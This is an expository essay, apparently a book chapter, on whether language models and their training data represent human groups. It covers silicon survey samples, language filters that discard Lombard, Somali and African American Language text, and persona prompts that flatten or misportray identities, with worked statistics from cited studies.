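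- The larger GPT-5.4 scored 1.199 on WVS and 1.262 on ANES. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on its smaller sibling on ANES, with 1.250, but did slightly worse on WVS.

Changing the temperature made almost no difference, and generating more respondents helped, but slowly. With 10,000 generated respondents for every 100 humans, the three models in that test still had RCGs of 1.09 to 1.13 on WVS, while Marginals had reached 1.003. No setting brought any language model below Copula.

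These models were mostly small and cheap, so stronger ones might do better, and the surveys covered only one country. Kumagae and Kaneko also didn't test agents built from long interviews, like Park's. Fuller answer histories improved results, which suggests that such agents would have an advantage, since they start with far more information about each person. But Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park and colleagues acknowledged their agents could predict individuals well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across a sample.

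A good RCG wouldn't be enough on its own, because coverage ignores proportions. In the divided Pellbridge, a silicon sample with 99 people who answer yes to everything and one who answers no to everything covers every resident, yet it would make the town look almost unanimous. The coin-tossing program also covers every resident, since each of the two real profiles appears in an eighth of its respondents. Its invented people would show up only in a check of how closely each generated respondent matches a real resident. Someone who buys a silicon sample should therefore ask for the marginals, both coverage measures and the human data behind them.

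### One answer, a range or a proportional sample

Even a perfect joint distribution doesn't settle how to present a divided group to someone who asks what it thinks. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review three aims researchers have set for language models. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views held in the group. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective the user specifies. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as people in the group do, so that P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x for group g, and P_H is the share of people in g who give that answer.

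Their example is a city that might expand its car-free streets. Half of the people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep cars where they are. A model that must give one answer can choose the broad expansion, which leaves out half of the city, or the version with exemptions as a compromise. Quetelet's warning applies to the compromise, since people on both sides may dislike it. A single answer is sometimes unavoidable, because a street either has cars or doesn't, but choosing one is a decision, and the distribution alone can't determine which choice is right.

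A list of all three views includes everyone in the example, but makes the 20% look as numerous as the 50%. Someone also has to decide how rare a view can be before the list omits it. A proportional sample avoids both problems if a researcher draws a thousand answers, but a user who asks once gets a single view at random. One user in five would read that the city wants to keep its cars, with no sign that most people disagree.

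Whether a model's proportions are right also depends on which group it is supposed to match. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large subgroups, one with 80% in favour of an option and the other with 20%. A model that reverses these figures still gets the overall 50% right, although it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each subgroup. Steering the model towards one subgroup wouldn't help, because it would give the other's view. Of the 29 studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, only four tested whether a model covers the range of views, and all four did so for a general population rather than a particular country or subgroup.

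On Pellbridge's cannery estate, 40% of adults want street signs in two scripts, 25% don't, and 35% have never thought about it. A single answer would reflect only the view of the 40%, and a list of the opinions for and against would leave out the 35%. If answers were sampled in proportion, about one in three would be "I've never thought about it." The council would be better off with the three percentages.

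## Who is in the training data and who is left out

Percentages like these are only useful if the people on the estate who answered are a good guide to those who didn't. Researchers usually claim this by calling their data "representative". In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word's use through more than a century of surveys. They conclude that it "can rarely stand alone", because it has several meanings and each requires different data.

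### Four meanings of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued the uses of "representative sample" in 1979. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) recount in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* that one use was praise without evidence. They found the same use in a 2021 dataset of questions about time, which its makers call "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Four other meanings are more specific.

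"Representative" can mean typical. In 1929, Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana. They wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they knew was unusual for an industrial city. They then left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Chasalow and Levy, drawing on the historian Sarah Igo, conclude that the Lynds' idea of a typical community was partly an idea of what America ought to be.

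A representative sample can also be a miniature, in which every subgroup has the same share as in the population. No sample can do this for every attribute at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 500 leaves more than half of the combinations empty. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe an attempt to balance the pictures of people in ImageNet, which worked for only one attribute at a time because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures.

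Coverage means that the sample includes every relevant subgroup, in any proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to Noah's ark, which carried every kind of animal but could not be used to estimate the number of ants.

"Representative" can also mean that a sample supports accurate conclusions about the population. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word to methods of sampling and estimation instead of to samples. Such a method can give some people a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows those chances and corrects for them.

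Proportion and coverage conflict when a group is small. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 residents, 900 first learned to write in the Latin alphabet and 100 in another script. In the larger group, 20% put a bar through their 7s, compared with 80% in the smaller group and 26% in the whole town. A researcher has time to visit 50 people, chosen at random within each group.

A proportional sample has 45 people from the larger group and 5 from the smaller. The typical error is about 5.5 percentage points for the town as a whole, but about 17.5 for the smaller group. If the researcher visits 25 people from each group instead, the typical error for the smaller group falls to 7 points. The raw total would then suggest that half the town writes 7s with a bar. Weighting the groups 90 to 10 corrects this, but the typical error for the town is then about 7 points, somewhat worse than with the proportional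 sample. The better sample depends on whether the researcher mainly wants to know about the town or the smaller group.

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a proportional sample is the wrong aim. A developer wants to test a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese, an official language of ten countries. A random sample of Portuguese posts would be mostly Brazilian. "Bicha" is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal, so the program could do well on the test and still wrongly flag posts from Portugal about waiting in a queue.

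### Ten million ballots

Making a skewed sample larger doesn't make it representative. From 1920, the American magazine Literary Digest posted ballots to huge numbers of people before each presidential election and counted the replies without weighting them. It picked the winner four times in a row. In 1936, it sent out 10 million ballots and got 2.4 million back. The count showed Alf Landon beating Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won in a landslide.

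Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* identifies two main faults in the *Literary Digest*'s 1936 election poll. First, the magazine wanted to know about all voters but took most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations. During the Depression, people with telephones and cars tended to be wealthier and more likely to support Landon. Second, only 24% of those who received a ballot returned it, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so.

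If the 2.4 million had been a random sample, the typical error would have been at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,400,000), or about 0.03 percentage points. But this formula covers only the error due to chance in random sampling. Posting another 10 million ballots to car owners would not have changed the bias from asking the wrong people.

George Gallup promoted his own, smaller polls as the scientific alternative because they aimed for a cross section of the public. But according to Igo, the early Gallup polls included too few Black Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because these groups didn't fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

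People who train language models on web text have much the same problem as the magazine. They have billions of documents by people who had some reason to write in public, but no list of everyone else. Salganik thinks haphazard data can still be useful, because researchers who know how the data came about can give more weight to the kinds of people who are scarce in them. How well this works depends on how many of those people the data include.

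### From a tenth of the town to 1.2% of its data

Suppose the town up the coast copies Pellbridge's handwriting project. Half of the larger group hand in a sheet, but only a tenth of the smaller group do. Of the rest of the smaller group, some never heard about the project, some rarely write in Latin letters, and some don't want to take part. The scanning software keeps 90% of the larger group's sheets but only 50% of the smaller group's, because its makers tested it on handwriting like the larger group's.

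| | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Sheets handed in | 450 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Sheets after filtering | 405 | 5 | 1.2% |

Each stage multiplies the ratio between the groups by the ratio of their sheets' survival rates. Here (100/900) × (10%/50%) × (50%/90%) = 1/81, or five sheets to 405. The person at the scanner might not notice a problem, because the software rejects only 50 of 460 sheets.

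Reweighting can restore the proportions. Each remaining sheet from the smaller group stands for 100/5 = 20 residents, and each sheet from the larger group for 900/405, or about 2.2. Weighting the sheets by these numbers gives the smaller group a tenth of the influence on the model again, but makes estimates about the town less precise. A standard formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each sheet. Here it gives 250, so estimates from the 410 weighted sheets are about as precise as estimates from 250 equally weighted ones.

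The bigger problem is that the smaller group's whole share now depends on five people. If half the group has some habit, an estimate from five random members is typically off by 22 percentage points. A habit shared by ten of the group's hundred members would be missing from all five sheets 58% of the time, and weighting the sheets differently cannot recover it.

The five probably aren't a random selection either. Their sheets passed a filter that favours writing like the larger group's, so giving them more weight may make the smaller group's writing look more like the larger group's than it is. A generative model trained on those five sheets nine times as often as on the others is also more likely to memorise them.

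### Who writes in public

Some languages are underrepresented online before anyone collects training data for a language model. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compared the strength of 7,613 languages in daily life with their presence online. It measured strength by the number of first-language speakers and how securely parents pass the language on, and online presence by the number of web pages, Wikipedia articles, datasets, models and archive entries. About 27% of the languages were above the median for strength but below it for online presence. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little content on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence.

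Khanna and Li describe these roughly 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers. If they mean millions each, this can't be right for most of them. At two million each, the languages would have four billion speakers in total, about half of humanity, without counting English, Mandarin, Spanish or any other language that is well represented online. A language only had to be above the median to qualify, and most languages are small. Still, a language can be secure in daily life and nearly absent from the web.

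The comparison also leaves out private messages, as Khanna and Li acknowledge. People who chat in their language on WhatsApp all day produce many messages that web crawlers can't reach, and they may prefer to keep those messages private.

### Labels and what is behind them

Software sorts most web text by language, using a fixed set of labels. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. It points out that text in a language without a label is either deleted or filed under another language. One widely used program has labels for 176 languages, while the one used for FineWeb2 has 1,880.

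Text labeled as one language may be in another. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another large collection, fluent speakers of 23 languages checked an average of 348 documents per language. They found few in the wrong language, except that the Bosnian data was mostly Serbian and the Asturian data often contained Spanish. The Bosnian result partly depends on how one separates two very similar languages, much as descriptions of the Dai depend on who is counted as Dai.

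Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, but no agreed spelling, and people mostly speak it rather than write it. For Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, a native speaker of one of its eastern varieties checked 100 random examples from each of a range of text collections. The speaker marked each example as usable, as repetitive filler or as wrong. A classifier then sorted the Lombard text by spelling system, which roughly separates western from eastern varieties. These are six of the results:

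| Collection | Listed examples | Usable | Eastern spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, with English | 8,725,803 | 1% | 9% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 3% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 13% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 98% |
| OLDI Seed, with English | 6,193 | 99% | 0% |
| FLORES+ devtest, with English | 1,012 | 100% | 12% |

In the collection with the most text labelled as Lombard, only one in a hundred sampled examples was usable. With a sample that small, the true share could be as high as 5%, which would still be very low. In the HPLT sample, 87% of the examples were in another language or in none, so the low error rates that HPLT's own check found for most of its 23 languages are a poor guide to data quality in a language like Lombard.

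Filler made up 93% of the CulturaX sample, almost all of it short Wikipedia entries that bots had written about towns and stations, so CulturaX has less useful text in eastern varieties than it seems to. Nearly all of OLDI Seed, which people translated with care, is good Lombard, but none of the sample had an eastern spelling. FLORES+, a standard test for translation software, has such a low share of eastern text that a program could do well on it while handling the Lombard of Brescia or Bergamo badly. Signoroni and Rychlý adopt the term "representation washing" for claiming to include a language based on data like NLLB's.

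### What filters discard

Language-sorting programs also attach a confidence level to each label, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which to discard text. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on data filtered at different cut-offs and compared their scores on test questions. For Swahili, the best-scoring cut-off removed almost 65% of the documents. Much of the removed text probably wasn't Swahili. But a cut-off that improves test scores could also remove text that mixes Swahili with English, as many people write it, and the scores wouldn't show this.

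Quality filters involve similar choices about style. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. In all but one, a collection of educational text, a classifier assigned between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents to this variety. These figures are rough. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts, and even where the classifier was most confident, they found features of the variety in only 23%. Lists of search terms and musicians' names had often misled the classifier.

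The evidence on filters is stronger. Deas and colleagues applied 16 automatic filters to equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. An older method, a list of banned words, reduced the C4 collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%. The documents that a classifier identified as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%.

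The readers also thought that 51% of the texts in the filtered C4 with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be by a human at all, and others were companies imitating the style on social media. A model trained on this data could therefore learn a good deal about the variety from text that is a poor guide to how its speakers talk.

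Filters can also remove topics that a community writes about. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter that scores text by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. The paper acknowledges that news with many Somali names gets lower scores as a result. Such news is presumably often about Somali people and places. A native speaker judged all 20 documents sampled from the finished collection to be good Somali, but that sample cannot show what the filter removed.

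*Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model of the same name, takes a different approach. It filters for quality only in the 20 languages with the most web text and keeps all 1,811 languages in its main collection at their "natural frequency". This protects small languages from badly fitting filters, but it also lets through noise of the kind found in the Lombard collections. A language's share of web text can also be very different from its share of the world's speakers, so the collection represents the web rather than humanity.

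### Simulating Singapore

Models may be worst at simulating the groups that are scarcest in their training data. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy varies between groups in Singapore. The study used 2,012 people's answers to 214 World Values Survey questions and formed 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, each with at least 30 respondents. A language model had to answer as a typical member of each subgroup, and was right if it gave the subgroup's most common answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on 48 subgroups that combined two traits.

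Seven smaller, open models did worse overall. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, their average accuracy was lowest for Malays aged 35 to 44, at 38.1%, and highest for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, at 48.9%.

Some of this difference may come from the survey, which had only 41 Malays in that age group. The most common answer among so few people can easily be a fluke, so a model might lose points for a reasonable guess. But small samples can't explain all of it, because the models' accuracy was only 43.1% for Chinese respondents aged 45 to 54, and the survey had 298 of them. Accuracy also varied with religion, from 44.0% for Malay Muslims and 44.4% for Chinese Buddhists to 49.4% for Chinese Protestants.

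Tan and colleagues then trained the open models on the most common answers of the 50 other subgroups, using the same number of questions for each. Accuracy on the 48 new subgroups rose by an average of 17.4 points. They also report that training widened the average gap in error size between the best- and worst-simulated subgroups from 28% to 34%.

However, these percentages are relative to the largest error. For the groups by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 31.3% to 21.5% of the answer scale, and the smallest from 23.2% to 14.5%, so the difference between them shrank slightly, from 8.1 to 7.0 points. Accuracy improved for every group but remained unequal, even with equal amounts of data. Tan and colleagues suspect that biases from the models' earlier training are responsible, which is plausible, but they didn't examine that training data.

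A newer model, GPT-5.4, also had trouble with the same survey. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave it fourteen facts about each of the 2,012 respondents. On 27 questions, its answers matched the real person's only about 40% of the time. Virtually all the simulated respondents agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, although the real respondents averaged 1.24 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The simulation left out nearly everyone who disagreed, even though the model had received their descriptions, so a model can misrepresent a group that is included in its data.

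### "Please Don't Include Us"

A model doesn't necessarily represent a group better when it learns from more of the group's data. The Lombard audit is evidence of this, because the largest collection was almost entirely noise. Some people also don't want to be in the data at all. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us".

One reason to refuse to provide data is that data about a group gives others power over all its members, including those who provided none. If half the families on a housing estate fill in a survey, the council can make fairly good guesses about the other half. Even accurate guesses can do harm. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with census figures on mortality. Activists won laws against the practice in several northern states. They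 argued that death rates under slavery were no guide to the future and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures were, so a more complete census wouldn't have helped them.

Defenders of inclusion can reply that staying out has drawbacks too. Most of the data in research on the genetics of disease comes from people of European ancestry, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Refusal can also affect other members of the group. If one of the five people who represent the town up the coast withdraws, each of the remaining four has to stand for 25 residents instead of 20.

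These are good reasons to invite people to contribute and to explain what they would gain, but they don't justify taking people's writing without asking. People can ignore a survey, as three-quarters of those who received the Literary Digest's ballots did, but a web crawler usually collects their writing without their knowledge. Deas and colleagues want training data to represent African American Language better, but warn that collecting more of it without its speakers' consent and involvement could threaten their privacy and spread misleading versions of the language. They also cite a finding that African American users prefer chatbots that reply in mainstream English, so people may want a machine to understand how they write without wanting it to write that way itself.

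A model can still be accurate when some people refuse to take part, provided its makers change what they claim it represents. If the families on the cannery estate decline, the library can present its script as the handwriting of the rest of Pellbridge. That would be more honest than giving extra weight to a few sheets from the estate, though the council would have less reason to put the script on the estate's street signs. If the families disagree, someone has to decide whether each household may choose for itself. Some communities claim collective ownership of their data for this reason.

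The library also needs to record why people are missing. One family on the estate may have refused, another may never have heard of the project, and the scanner may have failed to read a third family's sheets. All three are missing from the finished dataset, but the library should leave the first family alone, visit the second and fix the scanner for the third.

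## How models distort the groups they portray

A model can learn from a group's data, receive a detailed description of its members and still get the group wrong, as happened with the simulated Singaporeans' views on immigration. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, a 2024 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, describes three ways this happens when language models are prompted to answer as a persona, with examples of each.

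Misportrayal means portraying a group as outsiders imagine it rather than as its members describe themselves. When GPT-4 responded as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that its views on immigration were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me" than in images. A sighted person might well imagine that blindness shapes someone's politics this way.

A model flattens a group when it portrays the group as less varied than it is. The models' descriptions of being non-binary in America often included complaints about people ignoring the speaker's pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they". A real participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

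GPT-4 also essentialised people by changing its tone according to the identity it was given. Asked to comment on a friend's plan to move to a new planet, it opened with phrases like "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a white man, although the question had nothing to do with race or sex.

A model can flatten, misportray or essentialise a group without making the other two mistakes. If it repeats one real letter from Pellbridge's cannery estate a hundred times, it flattens the estate but doesn't misportray it, since a resident did write the letter. If it writes a hundred different letters based on what the rest of the town says about the estate, it misportrays the residents without making them all alike. Essentialising can begin with the user, because asking for "a Black woman's view" of life on another planet already assumes that Black women share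 a view on the subject.

### Members, imitators and four models

To measure misportrayal, Wang and colleagues needed to know how members of a group describe themselves and how outsiders imitate them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members answered as themselves, while outsiders answered as they thought a member would. They instructed four language models to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity "living in America". They collected 100 answers from each source for each group and question.

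The main measure converts every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each of the model's answers, it finds the closest answer from a group member and the closest imitation by an outsider, then checks which of the two is closer on average. Five other measures compare word overlap, average similarity or ratings on a five-point scale. Applying all six measures to four models gives 24 comparisons per question.

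On what life is like in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for a white person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On two political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for a white person. The effect didn't appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic or rephrased something positively, tasks where identity made little difference to the answers.

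The six measures overlap, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be. The outsiders and the models were also both playing a role, which may have led them to dwell on the identity more than a person who has it would. Wang and colleagues removed explicit identity words before comparing, which helps, but a role-player can dwell on an identity without naming it. Even if role-playing explains the result, someone who reads a silicon sample in place of a survey is still reading role-played answers.

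The evidence of flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale.

Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had written, though there were exceptions, and names helped white personas less. This remedy can't be used for traits that names don't indicate, such as being blind or non-binary. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 or 1.4 didn't give its answers the variety of people's answers. At 1.4, they contained more distinct word sequences than people's, but only because they had become gibberish.

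Some researchers ask models to take on demographic identities only to get a wide range of reactions, for instance to a new app. They don't need demographic labels for that. Random personas, such as someone who has a cat named George and likes chicken and rice, produced at least as wide a range on three of the four models tested, and star signs or personality types did well on the fourth.

### Newer models and other prompts

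The four models date from 2023, and several generations have replaced them since. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. They had the models write self-descriptions and short social media biographies, then looked for marked words, which occur significantly more often for one group than for white or male personas.

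The self-descriptions of Black women personas stood out for "strength" and "resilience", and those of Middle Eastern men for "hospitality" and "ancient". Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least variety, and Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did badly. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group.

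The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. In all five models, marked words became rarer when the prompt used a surname or presented the identity as a reply to an interviewer's question. But surnames may work partly by hiding the group from the model. One model portrayed a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. On survey questions, names didn't help the best of the five models. Its average distance from real answers was 0.14 with names in any format, and 0.12 when an interview stated the identity outright.

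Larger models weren't better. Llama-3.3-70B gave one answer option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. It was good at finding a group's majority opinion, but its answer distributions were further from the real ones than random answers would have been.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well people and a language model predict the judgments of men and of women. People's errors rose sharply when they predicted for the other sex, especially when women predicted men's judgments, while the model's errors stayed about the same for both. Someone who can't recruit members of a group might therefore do better to ask a model than to ask outsiders to guess. These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, who found little misportrayal in rating tasks and much more in questions about people's lives and politics.

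### Text about a group and text by its members

According to Wang and colleagues, models misportray groups because text on the web rarely states who wrote it. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 letters from residents of Pellbridge's cannery estate and 1,000 from people in the rest of the town. Residents mention that they live on the estate in only 20 of their letters, because they usually have no reason to, while other people mention the estate in 80 of theirs. Outsiders therefore wrote 80% of the letters that name the estate. A persona prompt that includes "a resident of the cannery estate" steers a model towards text that names the estate, which is mostly written by outsiders.

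Adding a group's text to the training data can fail to improve the model's portrait of that group. One reason is that the text may not identify its writers as members. If residents of an estate wrote another thousand letters without mentioning where they live, the model would learn from their opinions without connecting them to the group's label.

The explanation also suggests why white personas did so badly on life in America. White Americans rarely mention their own race, so a text that calls someone white may well be by somebody else. Non-binary and blind people, by contrast, are often discussed by others. The explanation also fits the success of names, which often accompany a person's own writing. But Wang and colleagues didn't check who had written the relevant training text. A lack of members' text also can't be the only cause, because the study of peoples on China's border found that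 models left out facts they had learned.

### Does the training loss remove variety?

For flattening, Wang and colleagues blame the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. They argue that the usual choice, called cross-entropy or log loss, rewards a model for producing the likelier text and so erases differences within a group. I think this is mistaken. If p(x) is how often an answer x occurs in the data and q(x) is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

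L = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) measures how varied the data are, which the model can't change. D(p‖q) measures the mismatch between the data and the model, and is zero only when the model's probability for each answer matches its true frequency. If 70% of a group says yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61. At a probability of 0.99, the loss rises to 1.39 because each no adds a large loss, and at a probability of 1 the loss is infinite.

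Experiments agree with the formula. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs vary too little on a task and others' too much. Further supervised training on examples could increase or reduce this variety as needed, bringing it closer to the right amount.

Wang and colleagues could reply that no real model reaches the minimum of its loss. The training text about a group may also be flat already. If journalists who write about non-binary people keep bringing up pronouns, a perfectly trained model will do the same. The flattening then comes from who wrote the text, and changing the loss wouldn't help.

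### Tuning, guessing and sampling

Tuning on human preferences is a more likely cause. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared versions of the language model Qwen3-14B from before and after its developers tuned it to follow instructions and please raters. Each version answered each of 200 questions ten times at temperature 1. On average, the untuned version's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 distinct groups, and the tuned version's into 3.58. The tuned version gave essentially one answer to 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the untuned version. The questions came from a test of truthfulness, where more agreement can be an improvement. The answers were also grouped by shared words, so some of the lost variety was only in the phrasing.

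*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains how tuning can do this even when raters disagree. In the standard method, the best possible tuned model gives an answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the model before tuning, r is a score fitted to the raters' choices, and β controls how closely the tuned model must stay to the old one. Suppose the old model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. The scores then satisfy exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the tuned model's odds of A are 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, it gives A 60% of the time, like the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and A appears 98% of the time.

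A small β therefore works much like a low temperature, except that it is built into the model. Raising the temperature later doesn't simply reverse this effect. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.999, a temperature of 1.4 only reduces this to 0.993. In longer answers, that temperature also causes the kind of nonsense that GPT-4 produced.

*SimBench* (2025) found that tuned models simulate people better than untuned ones on questions where people mostly agree, but worse on questions where they disagree. A developer who tests only questions with broad agreement would conclude that tuning improves the simulation.

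Preference tuning is not the only cause. One of Wang's four models was trained on conversations without the usual safety and moralising replies, and it flattened groups too. Ku and colleagues altered two models to remove their safety training and got opposite results. The spread of simulated answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90 times the human spread for gpt-oss, but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. Researchers whose work is reviewed in *The One-Word Census* (2026) also disagree about whether the narrowing starts during preference tuning or during the supervised training before it.

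Another cause is that a persona contains little information. Suppose a person's age, job and education account for a fifth of the variation in an opinion. Guesses from these facts that minimize squared error will have only a fifth of the real variance, even if the guesser has no bias against variety. Ku and colleagues suspect something like this, because the conventional statistical methods they tested also lost variety.

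A low temperature can have the same effect, but it made very little difference in Kumagae and Kaneko's tests of silicon samples. That makes sense if tuned models are already nearly certain of one answer.

### Answers that follow from the persona

Flattening can be hard to see in the total spread of answers. If X is a persona and Y an answer, the total variance has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)].

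Variation among people includes differences between those with different personas and differences among those who share a persona. A model can produce too much of the first kind and too little of the second, and still get the total variation about right.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found almost exactly this. They described each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, in 31 facts: the person's country, nine details such as age and health, and 21 answers about personal values, such as how much following rules mattered to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each person, one question at a time. For the people and for each model, a regression estimated how much of the variation in answers the 31 facts could predict. The table sets the variance of the real answers to 1.

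| Source of answers | Predictable from persona | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination because the persona determines the model's answers far more than it determines real people's. People who share a persona differ much more in reality than in Gemini's answers, even though the total variation in those answers looks reasonable.

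A lack of information can explain only part of these figures. A program that gave the best guess for each person would have a predictable part of 0.192 and a remainder of zero. A lack of information could therefore account for the models' small remainders, but not for their large predictable parts, which mean that the models treat the persona as more informative than it is.

The models seem to rely mainly on facts about a person that are close in meaning to the question. When asked whether children should learn obedience, GPT-5-mini drew heavily on how much the person valued following rules. For both models, the predictable part of the variation in answers was 1.22, larger than all the variation among real people. On whether the government should reduce differences in income, valuing equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% of people's.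 Many Europeans who value equality evidently don't hold the view on income differences that the model attributes to them.

The exaggerated facts were mostly personal values, not group labels, so this isn't quite essentialising in the usual sense. Country contributed less to GPT-5-mini's answers than to people's (0.037 against 0.060), though it contributed more to Gemini's (0.087). A model can stereotype people who like rules without stereotyping a nation.

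Repeating the questions didn't restore the missing variety. When Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for 1,000 of the personas, the variance between repeated answers was 0.098, about 12% of the remaining variance among people. Withholding the three most influential facts for each question didn't help either, and raised the share of the most common answer from 45% to 55%. The model fell back on typical answers when it had less information, whereas a person might have become less sure how someone would answer.

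The models' answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. By one measure, people's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, compared with about five for the models' answers. This helps explain the respondent coverage gap.

Some of the remainder among people is surely noise, because participants misread questions or answer carelessly. But noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical answer to account for the whole gap with GPT-5-mini. The design of the prompt is a more serious worry, because the list of values always came directly before the question, which may have made the models rely on it. Suchecki and Florès didn't try another order.

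### Musical tastes

In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied musical taste, where people's real habits may differ greatly from what people write about them. They used a 2012 survey in which 9,249 Americans said whether they liked to listen to each of 17 kinds of music. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and income, and whether the person lived in a city. Together, the models answered 60 times per person, producing 554,940 synthetic respondents.

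Synthetic respondents liked between 40% and 46% of the music genres on average, depending on the model, while real people liked 24%. For folk music, 82% of the respondents simulated by GPT-4.1 liked it, compared with 19% of the real participants.

At the same time, the models exaggerated many differences between groups. With other traits held constant, white participants in the survey were 11 percentage points less likely than others to like hip-hop, but the simulated gap was about 43 points. Women were 11 points more likely to like Broadway musicals in the survey, but 56 points more likely in the simulation. Income was almost unrelated to liking classical music in the survey, but the simulation linked the two, as if Americans still divided music into highbrow and lowbrow.

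The simulation tended to shrink differences that don't fit a stereotype. Among real participants, women liked country music about 5 points more than men did, and the simulation nearly erased this gap. It also halved white participants' tendency to like gospel less. A user who checked only whether groups differed would find many differences, but they would often be the wrong size or involve the wrong music.

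The simulation reproduced the links between tastes even less accurately. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one genre went with liking another, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all 136 pairs. The average was similar in the simulation (0.25) and the survey (0.26), but the scores for individual pairs were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Blues and classic rock went together in the survey (0.40) but hardly at all in the simulation (0.04), while hip-hop and bluegrass went together in the simulation (0.61) but hardly at all in the survey (0.07).

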